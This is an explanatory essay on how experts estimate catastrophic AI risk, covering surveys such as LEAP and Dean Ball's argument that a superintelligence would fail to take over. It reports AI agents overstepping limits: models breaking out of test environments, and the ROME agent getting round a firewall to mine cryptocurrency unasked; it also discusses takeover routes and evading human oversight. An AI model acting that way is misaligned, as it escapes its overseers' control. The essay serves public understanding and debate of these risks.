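# Why some policy experts judge catastrophic AI risk to be low, and how such judgements can be scrutinised

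## What is being claimed when AI risk is called low?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or another permanent disaster for humanity. Researchers, forecasters and government advisers have argued for years about how likely this is, with estimates ranging from a small fraction of 1% to near certainty. The debate took place mostly among specialists until September 2026, when it reached the general news. Policymakers and their advisers then had to state their views on it publicly.

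### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, after about three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

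Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, noted that researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time a current manager, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

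Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, considered it the first such warning to go truly mainstream and attributed part of its reach to the summer's news. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. As recently as that March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had treated the subject as one the public no longer discussed.

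Much of the press reaction was critical. Forlini complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, produced no documents and proposed no legislation. Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well, because he left two months before his shares would have vested. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the wider charge that AI risk warnings are marketing by pointing out that the company leaders now giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote.

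Responses in Washington were divided. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. President Trump replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Vice-President Vance said Americans should not be scared and compared the companies' request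 for regulation to a Trojan horse.

These replies have little in common, though the news reported them as rejections of the same warning. According to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for talking up things that would never happen. That is a forecast, though it has no number or date. Vance questioned the companies' motives but made no forecast. He also said that new technologies always bring risks as well as benefits, a view that someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% could share.

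### Four meanings of "low"

Hubinger's number is a *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains for general readers that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many people quote a p(doom) without saying which outcomes it covers or by what date.

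An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It need not kill anyone, since people could survive but never again control what happens to them. Forecasting researchers have defined a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that means more than 800 million deaths, but billions of people could survive and the world could recover.

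Many of those who call AI risk low are talking only about extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replying directly to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), told readers not to worry about that scenario, arguing that even someone who grants hostile, superintelligent machines still has to explain how they would annihilate the entire species. He also wrote that AI is already doing harm and that the growing power of the AI companies is itself highly dangerous. Similarly, the journalist Carl Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people far more than he fears AI itself. Someone with this view could, without contradiction, put the probability of extinction at one in ten thousand and that of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a billion people at one in fifty.

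A stronger claim is that AI is unlikely to cause even mass death. Extinction within a few years is one form of catastrophe, so catastrophe is at least as likely as such an extinction and may be much more likely. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes close to making this claim. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He considers the mayhem worrying but avoidable.

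Other people say "low" when they mean that nobody knows. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that forecasts may be reasonable at one year and even at five, but that beyond this their accuracy is so hard to judge that they are almost useless for policy, and that governments with limited money should hesitate to spend it on risks they cannot quantify. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) similarly objected that the public hears Hubinger's "10%" as an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This view gives no estimate of the risk, so anyone who accepts it has as little basis for saying 0.1% as for saying 10%. But a legislator who hears "too uncertain to act on" will probably vote the same way as one who hears "very unlikely", which may be why people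 so often treat the two as the same claim.

Calling AI risk low can also be a claim about policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy intervention nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean that AI will change little. Their position depends on the institutions that would control AI, so anyone who holds it should become more worried if those institutions weakened, even if the technology did not change. Someone who thinks that superintelligent machines could never overpower humanity would not have that reason to revise their estimate.

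The *low-risk view* is that AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. People can hold this view and still expect AI to cause lesser harms. The *concerned view* is that the probability of such a catastrophe is high enough, often 10% or more, to call for strong measures now. People who say only that the risk is unknown hold neither view, though both sides tend to claim them.

### Comparing two numbers

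Even the three Anthropic researchers who agreed with one another in September made different claims, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed together. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away, without giving a probability. Hubinger gave a probability that all humans would die within ten years. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, which covers more outcomes than Hubinger's claim but a shorter period.

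News coverage changed the claim further. The post's ">10%" is a lower bound that someone who believes 11% or 60% could truthfully write, but headlines reported it as 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the post. This changes the claim substantially, because the number then describes a world that neglects the problem, and someone who expects safeguards could accept it and still think the overall danger small.

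Estimates of AI risk can refer to different events. Scribner reproduced expert estimates that, if the world continues on its present path, dangerous AI capabilities have about a 21% chance of causing "catastrophic harm" by 2030, and false information about a 13% chance. The experts presumably did not think false information would cause extinction, so their figures are not comparable with Hubinger's. Small changes in a question can also affect the answers. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer rose from 5% to 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of the AI, although the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one.

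*By when?* Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has a well-known estimate of 10 to 20%, and journalists quoted it in September as support for Hubinger. But Hinton at one point gave it a horizon of thirty years, as the writer Andrew Doyle recalls. Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that the risk is the same in every decade. A 10% chance over ten years then becomes 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty. Hinton's range, cut down to ten years, comes to between 3.5% and 7%. On that reading he is less worried than Hubinger, though the published figures look alike. (Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".)

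The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time is doubtful. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about future ones. According to Scribner, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also found that today's systems cannot cause a loss of human control. A person can therefore say without contradiction that the risk is low today and above 10% over the coming decade.

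Estimates of AI risk can differ because they cover different outcomes or periods, or assume different policies. One adviser might tell a parliamentary committee that the risk is 0.5% and another that it is 15%, and newspapers might report a thirtyfold disagreement. But if the first was estimating the chance of extinction by 2036, assuming that governments will tighten their rules as AI improves, and the second was estimating the chance of any existential catastrophe by 2100 if governments do nothing more, the two could agree completely. Asked the other's question, the first would then say 15% and the second 0.5%.

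An estimate that depends on a stated assumption in this way is a *conditional forecast*, a probability given on the supposition that some other event happens. Christiano's warning in September had this form. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted this among the signs of alarm, and it is alarming, but it does not give an overall probability. For that one also needs to know how likely the condition is. If C stands for the condition, then

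P(doom) = P(C) × P(doom given C) + P(not C) × P(doom given not C).

Suppose our two advisers now answer an identical question about the next ten years. Both accept a 50% chance of doom if C comes true and, for simplicity, a negligible chance if it does not. The first gives C a 2% chance and arrives at a 1% chance of doom. The second gives C a 40% chance and arrives at 20%. They agree about how dangerous a badly aligned superintelligence would be, but this time they do disagree about whether anyone will build one so soon and with so little preparation. That question is their *crux*, a question whose answer would change a person's estimate or narrow the gap between two people. If they argued only about their final estimates, they might never discuss it.

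### Who the policy experts are

Policy experts, in this dispute, are people whose work is to advise on law and public programmes: think-tank researchers, government advisers and scholars of public policy. Some have held more than one of these roles. Dean Ball, a think-tank analyst with a widely read newsletter, was a senior policy adviser on AI in the Trump White House. According to a critic's summary in *What if superintelligence is just weak*, he doubts that AI threatens human existence because he does not expect even a superintelligence to be powerful enough. Christiano, who reached a very different judgement, also worked in government. Narayanan, a university researcher, presented the argument at a World Bank conference in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, with one part on how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks and another on what policymakers should do.

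Their judgement matters because elected politicians can seldom test the warnings for themselves. Axios called the September statements impossible to validate or appraise, but in the same passage urged members of Congress to take notice of them. It is usually advisers of this kind who turn such a warning into a bill, or into advice to leave the law alone. Their views on particular bills can change with the evidence. Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after a new generation of models impressed him.

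It is harder to say how far they deserve that weight. One reason in their favour is Marcus's doubt that staff at AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field. Judging whether a rogue system could defeat armies, or whether regulators would react in time, takes some knowledge of armies and regulators. But company researchers see models months before anyone else, and an adviser who last looked closely at the technology a year ago may be judging outdated systems.

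A third group, *superforecasters*, consists of generalists whom researchers have selected for their accuracy on short-run questions about world events, such as whether a government will fall within the year. Most have no special training in AI or public policy. The reason to listen to them is instead their measured record of accuracy, which few policy experts or AI researchers have. However, they earned that record on questions that resolved within months or a few years, none of which was about the end of humanity.

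## What probabilities do policy experts give?

Few policy experts have published their own probability, so most evidence about their estimates comes from surveys, which usually report the median (the middle answer when all answers are ranked by size). The closest thing to a direct answer comes from a panel that mixes policy experts with other specialists.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were from the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy, many of them at think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment.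 The policy group includes members from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and from the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of it. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Each month the panel receives five or six questions and the rules the institute will later use to decide what happened. Members give a probability or a range and write down their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the institute awards prizes for accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe.

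Scoring rules that reward accurate forecasts work less well for very small probabilities. The well-known Brier score penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Misreporting a belief therefore adds the square of the misreport to the expected penalty. Someone who believes 50% and writes 59% adds (0.59 − 0.50)² = 0.0081. Someone who believes 0.1% and writes 1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, a hundred times less, despite overstating the risk tenfold. Forecasts about 2100 also cannot be scored for decades. Prizes may therefore do very little to improve the panel's forecasts about the end of civilisation, even if they greatly improve its forecasts about next year.

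The first three surveys covered AI's progress, its use in science and its spread through society. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between professions, covering every forecast with a clear bearing on the speed of AI progress. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals expect much the same future, which counts against the common belief that economists are more sceptical than company staff. Individual experts, however, disagreed a great deal. A quarter expected drugs discovered with AI to account for at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

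### Forecasts of catastrophe

The panel took up catastrophic risk in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results. Panellists were asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe as defined earlier (the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period).

Experts answered separately for two versions of the year 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers and not much more. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

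| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All six figures are conditional forecasts, so none is the experts' overall estimate. The forecast risk is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow one over the longer periods, and about twelve times as high over the shortest. The 10% in the bottom row shouldn't be read as support for the concerned view, because that view is about existential catastrophe.

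In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median was 15% by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute divided each person's AI figure by their total to calculate AI's share of the century's catastrophic risk. Among experts, the median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a low share regarded the main dangers outside AI as substantial.

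The same experts considered lesser harm likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Given the 1% to 5% for a catastrophe by the same date, most of the panel seems to expect AI to do serious damage but to think mass death unlikely.

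Some other answers concern outcomes that a death toll would miss. If progress is rapid, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. A lasting AI-supported tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe, but it would appear in the table above only if it also killed on a huge scale. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. They gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

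The institute's summary gives one median for all experts, with no separate figure for policy professionals. The first three surveys showed no differences between professions, which is some reason to think that policy professionals' median would be similar. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, likewise found only small differences when they compared AI policy researchers with economists, company staff, superforecasters and the public. But both studies asked about technology and the economy. People in different professions could agree about how good AI will be in 2030 and still disagree about whether it might kill a billion people, because that also depends on what they think of armies, governments and public health systems.

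### How much the pace of progress explains

LEAP's two scenarios make it possible to test a common explanation of the dispute, that people with low estimates simply expect slower progress. Take two advisers who both accept the panel's medians for 2100, 2% in a slow world and 10% in a rapid one. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and her overall probability of catastrophe is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

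The second gives rapid progress a 60% chance and arrives at

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%.

They disagree sharply about the technology, yet their estimates differ by a factor of less than two and a half. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, the factor would be only five, so views on pace alone cannot explain estimates a hundredfold apart, such as 0.1% and 10%. An adviser who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely and still puts the overall risk at 0.1% must put the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress at no more than 0.17%, about a sixtieth of the panel's median. The main disagreement is then about what very capable machines would do and whether people could stop them.

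The calculation is only a rough guide. It leaves out a middle scenario of moderate progress, although anyone who puts the risk there between 2% and 10% will still get an overall figure in that range. Also, combining the median for each scenario may not give the median of the experts' overall probabilities. Suppose three experts give 1%, 2% and 6% for the slow world and, in the same order, 19%, 4% and 10% for the rapid one. The medians are 2% and 10%, which average 6% if the two worlds are equally likely. But the experts' own averages are 10%, 3% and 8%, with a median of 8%.

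Karger and colleagues found a similar result for economics. They asked people directly how likely each scenario was, and the average economist gave the moderate and rapid progress scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. They also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect growth and jobs, and less because they had different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive.

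### Surveys of security and foreign policy specialists

Some surveys reach policy people more directly than LEAP does but ask a different question. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. This is striking because their profession is used to living with nuclear weapons, but we can't tell from this how large they thought the risk was or how much they would accept. The majority would include someone who expects a 0.02% risk and would accept 0.01%, but not someone who expects 5% and would accept 10%.

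Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* also expected that within a few years there would be AI resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition of their own. The gap may come partly from the definitions and partly from who agreed to take part.

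*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports the results of a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, which collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents used sliders to estimate how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035 and how coherent the rules governing it would be. More than 80% expected the rules to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. More than 70% believed that a serious AI accident would push countries towards more coherent rules.

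CFR's figures are relevant here because some low estimates depend on the expectation that governments will respond in time, which most of its respondents would question. CFR did not ask for a p(doom), and its figures cannot be converted into one.

Much higher percentages came from a panel of 272 specialists, including policy advisers, in a study by two MIT research groups. The panel assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. As summarised in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it judged each one more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if developers and governments took practical precautions. LEAP's median for 2030 was 1% at most. Much of the difference comes from how the MIT panel defined a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the definition was more than a million deaths, more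 than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people. LEAP uses the $100 billion figure for its smaller harm event, which its experts thought more likely than not by 2050. The two panels' figures for "catastrophe" are therefore not directly comparable.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

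People with high estimates sometimes suspect that those with low ones have never studied the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this among technical experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field reported levels of agreement rather than probabilities.

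Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also agreed that such risks are overstated. Many did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, a central term in the field for the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Similarly, 41% of those less familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the term well.

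Field suggests that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. The data are consistent with this but do not establish it. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and people may have read about AI's dangers because they were already worried. The safety researchers might also account for much of the pattern. They knew the terms from their jobs, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. Most of the safety researchers came from the same AI safety fellowship in which Field carried out the survey.

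Field also ran a small experiment, giving each participant one of four short readings at random, three of which warned about advanced technology, and then asking for their views again. Their opinions barely changed. One excerpt is a weak test of what extensive reading would do, but if ignorance were the main reason for low concern, one might expect at least some effect. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too. None of this transfers easily to policy experts, whom Field did not survey.

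### Who answers and what they are asked

People who agree to answer questions about AI catastrophe may differ from those who ignore the invitation. Of the 881 people on the institute's list of policy professionals for LEAP, 96 took part. (The figure of 119 counts people by their current job and includes some from other lists.) Murphy and colleagues checked for one likely bias, ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and it has long treated AI as a major danger. Under a deliberately broad definition, which includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, 28% of respondents had such ties, compared with 14% of the people invited.

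The institute corrects for this by giving those respondents less weight, which made no meaningful difference to the panel's early results. The correction might matter more for questions about catastrophe, where people with these ties are more likely to differ from the rest of the panel. How much it matters depends on whether the results are reported as averages or medians. If affiliated members all said 10% and everyone else said 1%, the average would be about 3.5% with 28% affiliated and about 2.3% with 14% affiliated, but the median would be 1% in both cases. This is a good reason to prefer medians here. However, weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a prior interest in disasters.

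CFR's results show how much the make-up of a sample can matter. Its respondents were members of CFR or of a network of foreign policy institutes. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and only 11% worked at think tanks. Overall, 54% expected the ability to build the most advanced AI to spread widely by 2035. Only 32% of the oldest group expected it to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Excluding respondents aged 65 or older reverses the majority, with about 57% expecting concentration.

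Wording can have a far larger effect. In a study connected with its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Because the format and the examples changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. It suggests that many people have no settled estimate and form one using cues in the question. This may also be true of experts. They have thought about the subject for longer, but they have no experience of extinction to draw on either, and the machine-learning researchers described earlier also gave a higher probability to a narrower event than to a broader one.

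LEAP's first report misstated the result of one question. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario, but the survey had asked what *percentage of the panel* would choose that scenario when questioned in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, points out that these quantities differ. An expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 10% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best answer to the question would then be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Some respondents probably misread the question too, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

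The institute corrected the report, which now gives the figure as a predicted share of the panel. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that they can score a prediction about the panel in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal called this a fair point but still considered the question key, since only a few of the report's 18 questions asked about AI progress broadly. The error does not affect the 2% and 10% for catastrophe by 2100, because those figures take the scenario as given, but it does mean that the 23% is not a safe weight for combining them.

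## Why do some think even a superintelligent AI would fail to take over?

Anyone who expects rapid AI progress but thinks catastrophe very unlikely must have some reason to think extremely capable machines wouldn't cause one. Dean Ball gives one of the clearest in *2023*, a 2026 essay named after the year he formed its main ideas. He argues that even a superintelligence that wanted to take over the world would fail. The RAND Corporation, a US think tank that helped develop nuclear strategy in the Cold War, reached a related but more guarded conclusion about extinction.

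### Ball's argument

Ball's essay is discursive, but his case comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade.
2. Intelligence is the ability to find patterns in data. It is not knowledge, and most facts about the world do not follow from first principles.
3. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict exactly what many complex systems will do before they do it.
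4. Much important knowledge is secret, or lies scattered among people who could not write it down.
5. Learning more about the world therefore takes experiments, which cost time and money.
6. Taking over the world would involve many steps that require capital, dealings with complex systems, hidden knowledge and a way past human oversight.
7. So an AI that tried would very probably fail.

The first premise distinguishes Ball from sceptics who think AI will never be very clever. He grants that language models need far more examples than people to learn the same thing, but this doesn't reassure him, because no law of physics makes human learning the limit. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%.

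Ball disagrees with people who fear catastrophe about what a superintelligent AI could do. He argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, long the most prominent advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to Ball, Yudkowsky has claimed that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple. Ball asks readers to imagine a baby with a future IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because the child would lack the necessary observations.

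Ball's claim about prediction draws on *computational irreducibility*, an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes have shortcuts. Ignoring air resistance, a dropped stone falls about 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds, so we can calculate that it will fall about 44 metres in three seconds without first working out its position after one or two. A computationally irreducible process has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to go through all of them.

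Ball's example is a dry planet with mountain ranges that will soon acquire an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence receives a map and must predict exactly where every river, lake and ocean will lie in 50 years. It could probably predict roughly where water would collect. But rivers cut their own beds, which changes where later rain flows, and these changes compound over the 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the exact answer before the 50 years are up. He adds that every cell, animal, ecosystem and economy is a complex system in which the same difficulty can arise.

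Ball takes his point about scattered knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather what the many participants in an economy know. Ball applies it to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what TSMC knows. Other parts of its expertise exist only in the way its staff work together, so no single employee could explain them to a spy or a machine.

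Ball contends that an AI would fail to take over even if it had the wrong goals, wanted to take over and faced no safeguards designed for AI. He attributes this to the combination of obstacles, and does not claim that any one of them would be enough. He says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could go almost overnight from today's knowledge of molecular nanoengineering (building machines molecule by molecule) to complete mastery of it. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree about what to do if machines could make such leaps, and their central disagreement is about whether machines could.

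### Muddling through on alignment, and misuse

Ball expects people to "muddle through" on alignment, making occasional improvements but never solving the problem, and producing many misaligned systems along the way. He compares alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags, because customers will not let an AI negotiate or manage money for them unless they trust its judgement. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve it. He admits that nobody knows whether current methods will work on much more capable systems. He gives the example of a hypothetical future model, Claude 10, that runs so much of America's infrastructure that people can hardly imagine switching it off. If its successor learned this from its training data, he does not know how much harder alignment would become.

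*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, by the newsletter writer Alon (2026), is the most detailed reply to the essay. Alon doubts that markets reward alignment. A company can show customers that its model refuses to help make bioweapons, but nobody can yet show that a model shares human values rather than just behaving well while people watch. Alon also objects that muddling through works only if people can recover from each failure, and a sufficiently capable system might prevent them from correcting it.

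Ball answers that if no AI can take over, people can recover from any alignment failure. His relaxed view of alignment therefore depends on his argument about takeover, and anyone who rejects that argument needs another reason to be relaxed.

His low estimate covers takeover and extinction but not mass deaths from misuse, which worries him much more. He expects malicious people to use AI in ways that kill, and thinks some of the results may well be catastrophic. He told Wiblin that AI-assisted bioweapons were obviously a real threat, and recommended several layers of imperfect defences, including monitoring how people use AI models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

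This concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. A terrorist group with an AI model also has limited money, faces an unpredictable world and has to avoid the police. If such a group could still kill millions of people, the obstacles on Ball's list do not reliably prevent mass killing, and a misaligned AI might manage it too. The obstacles might still stop the AI from ruling the survivors or finding them all, which would be harder.

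### Does an AI need to predict the world exactly?

The most common reply to Ball is that a takeover would require less than he assumes. One commenter on the essay pointed out that forecasting the position of every lake is far harder than anything a takeover would require. The takeover in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, relies on ordinary politics, rapid factory-building and bioweapons. Alon accepts that no intelligence could perfectly predict a chaotic system, but argues that an AI would only need to handle complex systems better than people do.

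This reply seems right but incomplete. Irreducibility limits how many steps a prediction can skip, not how fast a computer can work through them. Weather forecasters run simulations that finish long before the weather arrives, and the results are useful despite being inexact. Ball's argument about the returns to greater intelligence is stronger. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superintelligence would face this limit, but the generals and ministers trying to stop it would reach it sooner.

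Games show that a player can win without foreseeing the course of play. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the position that Ball attacks, points out that Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But in Go, unlike in war or politics, the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board.

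Ball could also argue that uncertainty favours the defenders. A plan with many stages can fail because of one surprise, and the people opposing it may need only one lucky discovery. This is probably the best argument available to him here, and the replies do not really address it. It holds only if people would recognise what they had discovered and could still act on it, because an AI that could fail unnoticed would try again.

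Some of the disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. Bensinger and colleagues use the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Under that definition, there is little room to doubt that a superintelligence could win a war against humanity. Ball defines intelligence as skill at finding patterns, so his prediction that machines will be more intelligent than people within a decade doesn't imply that they will be better at running armies or companies. The two sides can therefore agree on when "superintelligence" will arrive while expecting machines with very different abilities.

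### Money, secrets, experiments and oversight

Alon takes the obstacles on Ball's list one at a time. On capital, Alon cites ROME, an AI agent built by researchers with ties to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, it found idle processors outside its permitted area, got around a firewall and used the processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Another agent, Truth Terminal, acquired more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency by promoting a token on social media. These cases show that an AI can obtain some money, but they are weaker evidence that one could obtain enough to matter in a world takeover, since a single advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars.

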